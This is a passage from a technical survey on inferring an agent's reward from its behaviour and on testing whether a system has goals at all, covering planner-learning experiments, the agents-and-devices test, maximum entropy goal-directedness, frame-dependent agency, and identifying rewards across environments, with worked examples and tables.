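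In one method, the network learned from 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 others. In another, which used no known rewards, the network first learned to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted its planner and the rewards together to fit the observed policies. Shah and colleagues also tried the joint adjustment without the imitation step. They measured the true reward an optimal planner would collect using the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. They also tested how well each planner and reward predicted the agent's actions after the walls had moved.

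| Source of the planner | True reward collected, average of 12 agents | Actions predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned jointly from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned jointly without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem. When the planner was restricted only by the network's structure and a mild penalty on its weights, the method predicted behaviour best but learned almost nothing useful about the reward. The same happened with the short-sighted and overconfident agents. Anyone choosing among these methods by their predictions would therefore have picked the one that was worst at inferring the reward. The 2.6% was identical for all twelve agents, which suggests that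 the inferred rewards contained no usable information about which agent had produced the behaviour.

Learning from known rewards worked much better, though part of its advantage over the assumed planners disappears when we account for approximation error. Replacing the network with an exact planning algorithm raised the score for the optimal agent from 86.9% to 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning biases. That is too pessimistic for noisy agents, since the exact algorithm scored only 8.7% on the noisy version of the optimal agent and 71.9% on average.

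*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids the planner and trains a network to map behaviour directly to reward. The network scored near the maximum on Shah and colleagues' grids with every type of agent. In a simulated robot task, it learned where to put an object from gestures that only reached towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

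Knowing the agent's goals in the training tasks rules out the indifferent planner in those tasks, because the agent's behaviour changes with its reward and that planner's would not. It doesn't rule out a planner that pursues rewards in the training tasks and ignores them everywhere else. A simplicity prior does help against this second planner, which needs extra instructions to tell the two kinds of task apart. But people may well plan differently in different settings. Shah and colleagues assume that the agent plans in the same way across similar tasks, and they describe this assumption as strong. The guarantee of Schwarzer and colleagues likewise requires that behaviour and rewards in use come from the same distribution as in training.

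That distribution also acts as the prior. Suppose the agents in training chose between Left and Right by coin toss, regardless of their reward, and Right gave a reward of 1 in 80% of the tasks while Left gave a reward of 1 in the rest. With unlimited data, the network would infer rewards of 0.2 for Left and 0.8 for Right from every recording, because those are the averages across the training tasks. It would therefore infer that a new agent preferred Right, even if that agent chose at random because it had no preference.

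### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Known goals also have to be set or assumed. In a simulation, the experimenter sets them. With people, an experimenter might offer a prize for reaching a square and assume that the participants want it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a preference or a mistake and cannot be deduced from observation alone. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want. Shah and colleagues' near-optimal start is another example, which excludes the negated pair by assuming that agents are reasonably good at getting what they want.

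Asking the agent what it prefers still requires an assumption. Speaking is also behaviour, and an indifferent planner can produce any statement as easily as any other. To treat "I'd rather be exercising than watching television" as evidence that watching television is a mistake by the speaker's own standards, as most of us would, we have to assume that people tend to tell the truth about their preferences.

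Looking inside the agent might provide better evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls his bet, either because she wants to win the money or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but they suggest opposite preferences. An observer who could read the program might be able to tell which preference Alice has, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that, but the variables in a human brain have no labels.

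## Deciding whether a system has a goal at all

The methods so far assume that the system has a reward and try to find it. But the agent in the two rooms might be a machine hard-wired to go Right, whose behavior can be predicted without a reward function, like the fall of a stone. An observer can therefore first ask whether it is worth attributing any goal to the system. The noise models and priors that made the constant reward improbable can help answer this question too.

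Most formal answers start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett held that this stance is justified when it is useful for prediction compared with alternatives such as the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up.

### Agents and devices

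*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's comparison into a calculation. It describes a system both as a device, by giving its output for each input, and as an agent, by giving a function it optimizes, from which an observer can predict its behavior.

They illustrate the difference with examples from Dennett. If we interpret a stone as wanting to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's laws. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe by its goal, because winning at Go takes a few words to state, while describing the network as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights.

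Let M_d be the probability of the recorded outputs averaged over all device descriptions, weighted by their priors, and let M_g be the corresponding average over all goals. The two kinds of description start with even odds, so Bayes' theorem gives

P(agent | recording) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

We can apply this test to the two rooms, starting in Left. If the system is a device, it has a separate probability of going Right for each room, each with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. If it is an agent, it wants to be in either Left or Right, with equal prior weight on each. It makes the worse choice with probability ε, which also has a uniform prior from 0 to 1.

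| Recording | Probability as a device | Probability as an agent | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Rights in 10 | 1/20 | 1/11 | 65% |
| 1,000 Rights in 1,000 | 1/2,000 | 1/1,001 | 67% |
| Switches rooms 10 times in 10 | 1/36 | 1/2,772 | 1% |

The system that switches rooms is almost certainly a device, because a simple rule predicts its choices and neither goal does. But choosing Right a thousand times is hardly better evidence of a goal than choosing it ten times. The odds in favor of a goal approach only 2 to 1, because the habit of going Right and the goal of being in Right predict the same choices. The goal has this small advantage only because the device could have had a different habit in each room. If we allow the device only one habit for both rooms, the odds are exactly even.

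### The gridworld experiments

Orseau and colleagues tried their test on a triangle moving through a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle has action probabilities that depend on the kind of square in front of it and its own last move, which gives 24 situations. Described as an agent, it has the goal of reaching one of the four balloons and makes mistakes at an unknown rate ε. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of each trajectory's probability, so lower numbers mean a better fit. A difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of 2.7.

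| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

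The preferred description has a probability above 99% in every row except the last. The slow trip to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's because the balloon is hard to reach, and a system without a goal would be unlikely to get there at all.

The model for the triangle that changes balloons differs in letting agents occasionally switch goals. Without that option, the agent's figure is 92.1, which is worse than the device's 64.5, and the conclusion is reversed. Allowing switches is reasonable, since people do change their minds, but it means that whether this triangle counted as an agent depended on what the observer assumed an agent can do.

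The 92% result for random movement is less meaningful than it looks. Choosing each of four moves with probability one quarter gives a figure of 138.6 for 100 steps. Pure chance is therefore about 20 times as probable as the device mixture, but the test compares only devices and agents. The experiments show that the calculation works as intended on clear cases, but not how well it would work on unfamiliar systems, because Orseau and colleagues steered the triangle themselves. They suggest comparing the test with human judgements as a next step.

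### Even odds and the list of goals

The even prior odds are an assumption. The trajectory that leads straight to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture, so an observer who initially believed that only one such object in a thousand was an agent would end up undecided.

The list of goals matters more. Suppose we add to the four balloons a fifth goal that rewards the triangle for each move around its circle. An agent with this goal would make all 25 recorded moves. With a prior weight of one fifth, the new goal lowers the agent's figure for that trajectory from 37.5 to 4.9, well below the device's 18.0, so the triangle is now classified as almost certainly an agent instead of almost certainly a device. The new goal is the indicator reward again, which rewards the system for whatever it does. It has no effect in the experiments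 only because the researchers left it out.

In the general version of the test, Orseau and colleagues replace the short list with a simplicity prior. Each device gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the number of bits in its description, and they suggest the same for goals. In the maze of 1,000 rooms from the previous section, the goal of reaching room 617 took 10 bits and a route planner took 500. The agent description contains only the goal, because the observer's definition of an agent already includes the planner. A device description must include both, so it takes 510 bits, and the agent's prior weight is larger by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰.

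That factor is also the most the agent can gain from leaving the planner out of its description, since any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding the planner to the description. Orseau and colleagues consider a speed prior for devices, which also penalizes long computations, to weaken this limit and make the calculation more practical. A device is then penalized for the time it spends planning, while an agent is not. They warn that everything may look like an agent if every device can also be written as one, by rewarding whatever the device does.

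To fix this, they give goals a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). The penalty grows by only 10 bits for the 10-bit goal but by 2,000 bits for a goal that copies a 2,000-bit rule, so the change most affects goals that merely copy behaviour. But they offer the factor of 2 as an example and don't derive it, and it can decide intermediate cases. Ignoring running time, if a system has a 20-bit goal and a 30-bit device description, a weight of 2^(−ℓ) favours the agent by a factor of about 1,000, and a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) favours the device by the same factor.

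### No behaviour is special to agents

The copying goals also appear in a theorem by McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They model a system's mental state, meaning its beliefs and goals, as an imagined environment with a success signal. The system counts as rational if it maximizes the probability of at least one success. They prove that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some such environment. The proof uses an environment in which success becomes permanently impossible as soon as the system deviates from that policy.

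So we can't recognize agents by looking for behaviour that only a goal could produce. McGregor and colleagues call this in a sense a "no-go theorem" and a challenge for the approach in *Agents and Devices*, which McGregor co-wrote. That approach can still work, because a simplicity prior can give these artificial goals a low weight. But when the behaviour is deterministic, the prior alone must distinguish agents from devices. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework can't rank the permissible interpretations, and they suspect that a way to rank them would have to come from limits on the system's reasoning.

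Such limits also affect which behaviour a goal can explain. Without them, a policy that chooses at random can never be uniquely optimal, but with them it can. Suppose a driver has to leave a motorway at the second exit and cannot remember whether he has already passed the first. His best policy is to turn off with probability one half at each exit, because always turning off makes him leave too early and never turning off makes him miss both exits. An observer who ignored his poor memory would mistake his random choices for indifference.

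The two groups also interpret their descriptions differently. Orseau and colleagues treat "agent" and "device" as alternatives whose probabilities sum to one, although they say that every physical system can be described either way. McGregor and colleagues treat a mechanism and a goal as compatible explanations of the same behaviour. On that view, a 65% probability that the system in the two rooms is an agent measures how much an observer with these priors gains by describing the system through a goal, and can't be the probability of a hidden fact about it. Biehl and Virgo avoid the comparison because their definition of an agent only requires the system's internal dynamics to be consistent with a rational interpretation, whether or not that interpretation predicts better.

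### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure the usefulness of a goal on a continuous scale. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses the soft-optimal policies from maximum-entropy inference, which have the highest causal entropy (unpredictability of the choices alone) among policies that earn the same expected utility. For a system with policy π and a utility function U, it is

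MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k) ) ].

π_β is the soft-optimal policy for U with inverse temperature β, and k is the number of available actions. The sum is over the system's decisions, and the expectation is over what the system does. MEG is the log-probability of the system's choices under the best-fitting soft-optimal policy, minus their log-probability under random choice.

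In their example, cheese lies to the left or the right of a mouse, which can smell where it is. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its candidate utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, so a soft-optimal mouse succeeds with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2β)). The best fit is β = log 2, which makes this probability exactly 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's choice is then

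0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.

Random choice gives a log-probability of log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, β grows without limit, the log-probability approaches zero, and MEG is 0.69. In the two rooms, an agent that goes Right 90% of the time scores 0.37 per choice for the goal of being in Right. This is the previous section's 0.53 bits of evidence per choice, measured in natural logarithms.

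Now suppose that the utility is a constant c. Every action has the same soft action-value, so whatever β is, each action has a probability of exp(βc)/(k exp(βc)) = 1/k. The best available prediction is random choice, and MEG is log(1/k) − log(1/k) = 0 for every system. The constant utility, which fitted every behaviour under plain optimality, explains nothing here. (This argument assumes, as MacDermott and colleagues do, that every state offers the same number of actions.)

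Because β is fitted, the units of utility make no difference. If we double U, halving β leaves βU and therefore every prediction unchanged. With β fixed at 1, doubling the mouse's utility would improve the prediction from −0.13 to −0.02 for a mouse that always finds the cheese, but worsen it from −0.53 to −0.82 for the 80% mouse. Adding a constant to U also makes no difference, so (0, 1) and (1000, 1001) have the same score, although the magnitude penalties in earlier sections treated them very differently.

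The highest possible score is log k per decision. A system reaches it when its policy is the only optimal one, which is the uniqueness condition from the section on margins. The hard condition rejected rewards with ties, but MEG only gives them a lower score. For an agent that always goes Right in the building with three rooms, the reward (0, 0, 1) scores log 3, or 1.10, per decision. The reward (0, 1, 1), under which Middle is as good as Right, scores log 3 − log 2, or 0.41.

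### Perfect failure and empty habits

The fitted β can also be negative, which describes a system that prefers worse actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, the same as a mouse that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a result was accidental, and consistent failure is as unlikely as consistent success. They also mention a signed version, which gives a negative score to any policy that does worse than random choice. The test for agents and devices gives a similar result in the two rooms. Since ε can be as high as 1, the goal of being in Left, combined with constant mistakes, predicts ten Rights as well as the goal of being in Right does.

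This symmetry is harmless if we only want to know whether the system's behaviour is related to the cheese. But like the negated pairs in the previous section, it could mislead anyone who wants to help the mouse.

A high score also doesn't show that a goal is the best explanation. MEG compares the goal with random choice, not with a simple habit. A door that always swings to the right would get the maximum score for the goal of being on the right if we described it as having two choices. Dennett's criterion is whether the intentional stance is useful, which depends on what else the observer could have used. The test for agents and devices includes such an alternative but requires a prior over devices.

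There is also no score at which a system becomes goal-directed. The maximum score increases with the number of decisions and available actions, so a mediocre player of a long game can score higher than a mouse that makes its only choice perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the total as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, so it is reasonable that a longer game allows a higher score. But it also means that we can't directly compare the scores of two systems if one had more decisions to make or more actions to choose from.

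### When the utility is unknown

If we don't know which goal the system might have, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a class of candidate utilities, so enlarging the class cannot lower the score. For utilities that depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three candidates: it prefers cheese, it prefers no cheese, or it doesn't care. If utilities may depend on the system's own actions, and the class is large enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little.

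To avoid this, MacDermott and colleagues choose a set of variables, such as the states of the environment, that leaves out the actions. They mention penalizing complex utilities as an alternative. Observers had the same two remedies for the indicator reward, restricting what rewards may depend on and using a simplicity prior, and the weakness is the same too. If the system pursues something the observer didn't think to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore don't treat a low score as evidence that the system has no goal.

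The score also depends on where the system spends its time. Suppose we consider only rewards for rooms and score the agent that always stays in its present room. If we start it in each room half the time, it chooses Left and Right equally often, so no room reward predicts its choices better than chance and its score is 0. If we always start it in Left, it chooses Left every time and scores 0.69 per choice for the goal of being in Left. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if they take the system to different places. They suggest testing how systems respond to changes in the environment, which might separate true goals from those that happen to fit in one setting.

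MacDermott and colleagues call their estimate of the score from a recording unbiased, but this can't be right if the observer fits β to the same recording. A fair coin has a MEG of exactly zero, but its estimated score is positive unless heads and tails come up equally often. For ten tosses, the average estimate is about 0.05 per toss. The bias disappears as recordings get longer, but it grows with the number of utilities the observer tries.

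One of their theorems implies that if tomorrow's state settles everything about next week that the system can influence, the system is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An observer therefore doesn't have to wait until next week, but also can't tell from a high score for tomorrow's state whether the system wants that state for its own sake or as a means to something later.

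### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithms on a 4 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without falling off a cliff along the top row, and the wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. The researchers calculated MEG for the environment's true reward and for an unknown utility, which they represented with a small neural network that assigned a number to each square.

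In one experiment, they enlarged the target from one square to four and measured the optimal policy each time.

| Length of target | MEG, true reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the task gets easier, though it rises slightly at the end. When many policies succeed, success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The score for an unknown utility stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest target squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicts its route better than the true reward does. The highest-scoring utility is therefore narrower than the goal the policy was optimal for, which means the method finds strong evidence that the agent has a goal but misidentifies the goal.

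With a target of one square, the unknown utility scores lower than the true reward. The maximum over a class that contains the true reward can't be lower, so probably either the search over neural networks stopped before finding the best one or the network could not represent the reward exactly. MacDermott and colleagues say that their algorithm only gives a lower bound.

In the other experiment, the agent acted at random a fraction ε of the time. Both scores fell almost to zero as ε increased, but at very different speeds. With ε = 0.1, the score was 26.1 for an unknown utility and only 2.4 for the true reward. The second score was probably so low because of the kind of mistakes the agent made, not how often it made them. If there are four possible moves, acting at random 10% of the time should lower a well-predicted agent's score by only about a quarter. But a soft-optimal agent rarely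 makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, while this agent's random moves were as likely to be towards the cliff as in any other direction. A low MEG for a known goal can thus mean that the observer has the wrong model of the agent's mistakes, even when the agent pursues that goal 90% of the time.

These experiments were small. Computing MEG requires running different policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues say it may be intractable for larger problems.

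### Averaging over goals instead of choosing the best

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two ways of generating a policy instead of looking for the best-fitting reward. The first draws a reward for every transition uniformly between −1 and 1 and takes the optimal policy, and the second draws the policy itself uniformly. A policy counts as more goal-directed if the first method produces it more often than the second.

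The constant reward does not affect this measure, because a continuous prior gives it zero probability. But the measure is affected by the unevenness of the uniform prior, described in the section on priors. In the two rooms, that prior makes "stay in the present room" optimal much less often than "always go Right", although the two are equally likely in a uniform draw of policies. An agent that stays put would therefore score much lower on goal-directedness than one that always goes Right. Yet a penalty for moving would explain staying put as simply as a reward for being in Right explains always going Right.

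### Cheese, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard object to MEG with variations on the mouse example. If the grid has no cheese, wandering at random gets the mouse as much cheese as any other behaviour. The same is true of a stone that cannot move, and of a mouse in a grid with a black hole that swallows it whichever way it goes. Random behaviour is indistinguishable from optimal behaviour in all these cases, so they worry that MEG is too permissive.

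This is a good objection to equating goals with optimality, since the reward is effectively constant in all these cases. It is much weaker against MEG, which is zero in each case. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this for the first two cases but are less sure about the black hole, because the mouse's moves do have an effect. However, MacDermott and colleagues' proof requires only that every policy earns the same utility, which holds here as long as the mouse has no preference about how it reaches the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard add that zero is the highest possible score in such a grid, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed towards cheese. That is correct, but no behaviour in that grid could be evidence of wanting cheese.

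Rajcic and Søgaard's point about granularity is more damaging. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and a tennis player may want to win, or to win in less than an hour. Many such goals predict the same behaviour, and CliffWorld shows that a narrower goal can even score higher than the true one. They also consider the case where two mice look for the cheese and each has to predict the other. The calculation then requires assumptions about how the mice reason about each other, and it quickly becomes intractable.

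A system may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that measures what a system can do in controlled tasks, then compares its behaviour with the best those abilities allow. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), this work found that goal-directedness in language models is measurably distinct from performance. The method helps with the immovable stone, for which the best achievable behaviour is to lie still, but the observer must know which task to test.

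### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that choices like these are unavoidable. They say we can only measure a system's agency relative to a reference frame, a set of commitments that the system itself doesn't determine. They start from a definition of agency with four conditions and argue that each one depends on such a commitment.

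- An agent has a boundary. But a person using a stick may include the stick or not, depending on the activity.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. Whether a causal model contains such a source can depend on which variables we put into the model.
- An agent has a goal. But even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°.
- An agent adapts to its inputs. A fixed rule that maps inputs to actions is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

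They argue that because the zero reward fits every system, we need an additional principle, such as Occam's razor or maximum entropy, to decide whether a system has a meaningful goal. The tests in this section support their argument. Orseau and colleagues needed a list of goals or a prior over them, and MacDermott and colleagues needed a set of variables.

But Abel and colleagues also call the choice of principle arbitrary. This is a stronger claim than saying that we have to choose one, and they give less support for it. Some principles could still be better than others. They themselves suggest, following Dennett, that we could select frames by their predictive or explanatory power, and they leave open which ways of selecting a frame are defensible. They also say they have no precise definition of a frame and no formal proof yet.

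Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than the system, so it can no longer serve as an objective feature. Abel and colleagues would probably accept this consequence, so the objection doesn't refute their view. Speed is also relative to a frame, and physicists measure it objectively once they have chosen one.

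Kagan and colleagues' more constructive reply is to look at how a system processes information instead of what it does. They distinguish systems that only react, systems that have a memory but follow fixed rules, and systems whose own activity changes their rules. They propose that only systems of the third kind can be agents, though not all of them are. This condition doesn't refer to rewards, yet it would exclude the stone and an unchanging habit of going Right. It would also exclude AlphaGo's network once its training is over, although Orseau and colleagues considered that network a strong candidate for the intentional stance.

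The proposal also does not clearly escape the problem of frames. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats as systems that merely react, but list "bang-bang" thermostats, which also just switch between on and off, as systems of the second kind. An observer still has to decide where the system ends and what counts as a change in its rules, two of the commitments that Abel and colleagues describe.

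How much the frame matters depends on the system. In the two rooms, the odds that an agent going Right has a goal were never better than 2 to 1, and a small change to the list of habits made them even. In the maze, the goal of reaching room 617 was ahead by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰. An observer could start with odds of a million to one against agents, double the penalty on goals, switch to a language that adds 100 bits to every goal, and still conclude that the system in the maze is best described as an agent. To reach a different conclusion, the observer would have to leave room 617 and the rooms around it off the list of possible goals.

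## Testing whether the evidence or the assumption chose the reward

An inferred reward depends on the agent's behaviour and on choices the observer made without evidence, such as how to list the agent's actions or which prior to use. To see how much such a choice matters, the observer can change it and infer the reward again from the same recorded behaviour. Any conclusion that changes came from the choice. The observer can also put the agent in a different environment, which tests the earlier inferred reward and provides new evidence.

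### A second button for Right

Suppose each room has one button for Left and one for Right, and a builder adds a second button for Right. The agent can still go to the same places.

If the agent always presses the original Right button, its policy can no longer be uniquely optimal, because the duplicate button does equally well (see the section on margins). Komanduru and Honorio's method requires a margin, so it has no solution. Ng and Russell's linear program still gives an answer, the constant reward. The best alternative is now the other Right button, so the observed action's lead is zero for every reward with y ≥ x. Only the size penalty remains in the objective, so every positive λ gives (0, 0).

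The observer can recover the old answers by grouping buttons that have the same effect into one action, but this works only for exact duplicates. If the new button leads to Left 1% of the time, it is a separate action, and the largest available margin falls from 1 to 0.01. Komanduru and Honorio's sample bound grows with the inverse square of the margin, so it becomes about 10,000 times as large.

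The maximum-entropy model gives an answer in every case, but the answer changes. With two buttons for Right and β = 1,

P(go Right) / P(go Left) = 2 exp(0.9(y − x)),

so the constant reward predicts that the agent goes Right two times in three.

| How often the agent goes Right | y − x with one Right button | y − x with two |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.44 | 1.67 |
| 67% | 0.77 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.77 |

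With the extra Right button, an agent that chooses its room by tossing a fair coin appears to prefer Left. Nine Rights in ten choices are also weaker evidence against the constant reward. They were 40 times as probable under the best fit as under the constant reward, and are now only 4.5 times as probable. If the 90% agent uses both Right buttons equally, MacDermott's goal-directedness score for being in Right falls from 0.37 to 0.15 per choice.

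For maximum margin planning, the result depends on the loss function. If the loss counts visits to the wrong room, the reward chosen for three moves to Right is still (−0.5, 0.5), provided the penalty on slack is large enough. If it counts wrong buttons, the reward is (0, 0), because pressing the new button three times then counts as three mistakes, and no reward for rooms can discourage that. A preference for Right would therefore increase the size of the reward without reducing the slack.

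*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines entropy relative to a reference measure, which assigns a weight to each action or range of actions. This makes explicit a choice that the maximum-entropy result depends on. For a finite list, the usual choice is to weight every action equally. Giving each Right button half the weight of the Left button restores the original 2.44.

When actions are continuous, the observer can't count them and has to choose a scale on which to spread probability evenly. Suppose a driver with no preferences can drive at any speed from 50 to 100 km/h. If the observer spreads the probability evenly over speeds, the driver's median speed is 75 km/h. If the observer spreads it evenly over minutes per kilometre, the median is 67 km/h. A driver whose median speed is 70 km/h could appear to prefer slow driving under the first choice and fast driving under the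 second.

The recording can sometimes help with this choice. If the agent goes Right 90% of the time but never presses the new button, a model with rewards only for rooms predicts its presses badly, because it expects the agent to use both Right buttons equally. The agent may not treat the two buttons as separate options. A recording that shows only rooms can't help in this way, because it doesn't show which button the agent pressed.

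### A different prior

More data can correct some of a prior's effects but not others. Suppose two observers give the rooms independent Gaussian priors with mean zero, and the first uses a variance of 1 while the second uses 0.1. After nine Rights in ten, their most probable values of y − x are 1.61 and 0.52. After 900 in 1,000, they are 2.42 and 2.29. With enough data the observers will agree about this difference, but not about the sum x + y.

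To see why, write d for y − x and c for x + y. The agent's choices depend only on d, so the likelihood is P(D | d), and Bayes' theorem gives

P(c | d, D) = P(D | d) P(c | d) / P(D | d) = P(c | d).

The recording D can change the probability of each value of d, but for any given d, the probabilities of the values of c stay the same as in the prior. If the prior links c and d, learning about d can change beliefs about c, but only through that link.

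The table shows what three observers believe once they have enough data to establish that y − x = 2.44. The exponential prior has a mean of 1 and rules out negative rewards, and its mirror image rules out positive ones.

| Prior for each room | Mean reward of Left | Mean reward of Right | Chance that Right is better than a place with no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 | −1.22 | 1.22 | 96% |
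| Exponential | 0.50 | 2.94 | 100% |
| Mirror image of the exponential | −2.94 | −0.50 | 0% |

All three predict the same behaviour in the two rooms, but they disagree about whether the agent would want to leave the building.

The same argument applies to any set of rewards that produce the same policy. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the ambiguity of a behavioural model and note that recordings of the policy cannot distinguish between the rewards. The prior alone therefore determines their relative probabilities. For a soft-optimal agent, these are the rewards that differ by shaping.

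A hard margin has no prior, but the rule for choosing among the rewards that satisfy it has the same effect. With a margin of 1, minimizing |x| + |y| gives the rewards between (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Minimizing |x − 5| + |y − 5| instead gives those between (4, 5) and (5, 6). No recording of the agent in the two rooms can show which set is right.

### Exchanging what the buttons do

Suppose the builder removes the extra button and swaps the wires of the other two, as in the section on entropy regularization. The agent would then press L 10% of the time under the log-policy reward and 90% of the time under a reward for being in Right. Each press of L is therefore nine times as probable under the reward for being in Right, and three presses in a row favour that reward by 729 to 1.

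The test also works for hard conditions. For an agent that always went Right, both (0, 1) and the indicator reward, which rewards pressing R, satisfied the uniqueness and margin conditions. If the agent presses L even once after the exchange, an observer who assumes optimality has to reject the indicator reward, although the press may have been a mistake. The agent must also know about the new wiring, since otherwise it could press R because it wants to be in Right.

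The agent might also press R half the time in both rooms, which matches neither prediction. We can work out what this would mean from the formula for all rewards that fit a soft-optimal agent. Each wiring has its own unknown function of states, ν₁ before the exchange and ν₂ after it. Let d₁ and d₂ be how much larger each function is in Right than in Left. Both wirings must give the same reward for each room and button. Comparing the rooms shows that d₁ = d₂, because the agent behaves the same way in both. Comparing the buttons gives

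0.9(d₁ + d₂) = (log-odds of pressing R before) − (log-odds of pressing R after).

| Presses R after the exchange | Extra reward for being in Right | Extra reward for pressing R |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.44 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 0 | 2.20 |

The original recording fitted all three rows equally well. Only one row fits the agent's behavior with both wirings, and that row determines the reward up to a constant.

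### How many environments are enough

Cao and colleagues prove this in general for soft-optimal agents. An observer who knows β can determine the reward up to a constant by watching an agent pursue it in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors. Rolland and colleagues, in the 2022 paper on multiple experts, give a condition for checking whether two environments differ enough. With n states, ν₁ and ν₂ have 2n unknown values, which must satisfy a set of linear equations because the reward is the same in both environments. The reward is unique up to a constant when these equations have rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of them are independent. In the two rooms the rank is 3, exactly what the condition requires.

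Changing the discount factor also distinguishes a reward for the room from a reward for the button. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, an agent that gets 2.44 for being in Right goes there only 77% of the time, because the reward for the room arrives one step later. An agent with the log-policy reward still presses R 90% of the time. An experimenter can't easily make someone less patient, but a 4/9 chance of ending the session after each move has the same effect as lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5, if the agent knows about it.

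However, starting the agent in a different room gives the observer no new information if the observer already knows its policy in every room. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards that rank policies the same way still do so wherever the agent starts.

An observer can test an optimal agent's preferences more precisely by choosing its environments. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied this kind of experiment in 2016. Suppose an agent prefers Right to Left, and we set their rewards to 1 and 0. We offer it a choice between staying in Middle forever and a gamble that puts it in Right forever with probability p and in Left forever otherwise. It accepts the gamble only if p is at least Middle's reward. If that reward is between 0 and 1, we can find it to within 0.001 in ten offers by halving the range of possible values each time. But a constant reward would also fit all ten choices, so the observer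 still has to exclude it by assumption.

The same problem arises when the agent's environment includes another agent. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a soft-optimal follower who responds to it. The paper proves that in some games, if the leader never changes strategy, no amount of data guarantees that the learned reward will be good enough for choosing a better strategy.

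A simple example shows why. A poacher values two sites at a and b and loses c if rangers are at the chosen site. If the rangers visit the first site with probability q and otherwise visit the second, the poacher's expected advantage from choosing the first is

a − b − c(2q − 1).

When q = 0.5, the penalty c drops out, so recordings of the poacher's choices don't show how much patrols deter the poacher. Changing q to 0.8 reveals c. Bergerault and colleagues propose a method for choosing such changes. With this method, the leader's loss from using the inferred reward shrinks as 1/√K after K interactions, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can achieve a faster rate in general.

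### Transfer in adversarial IRL

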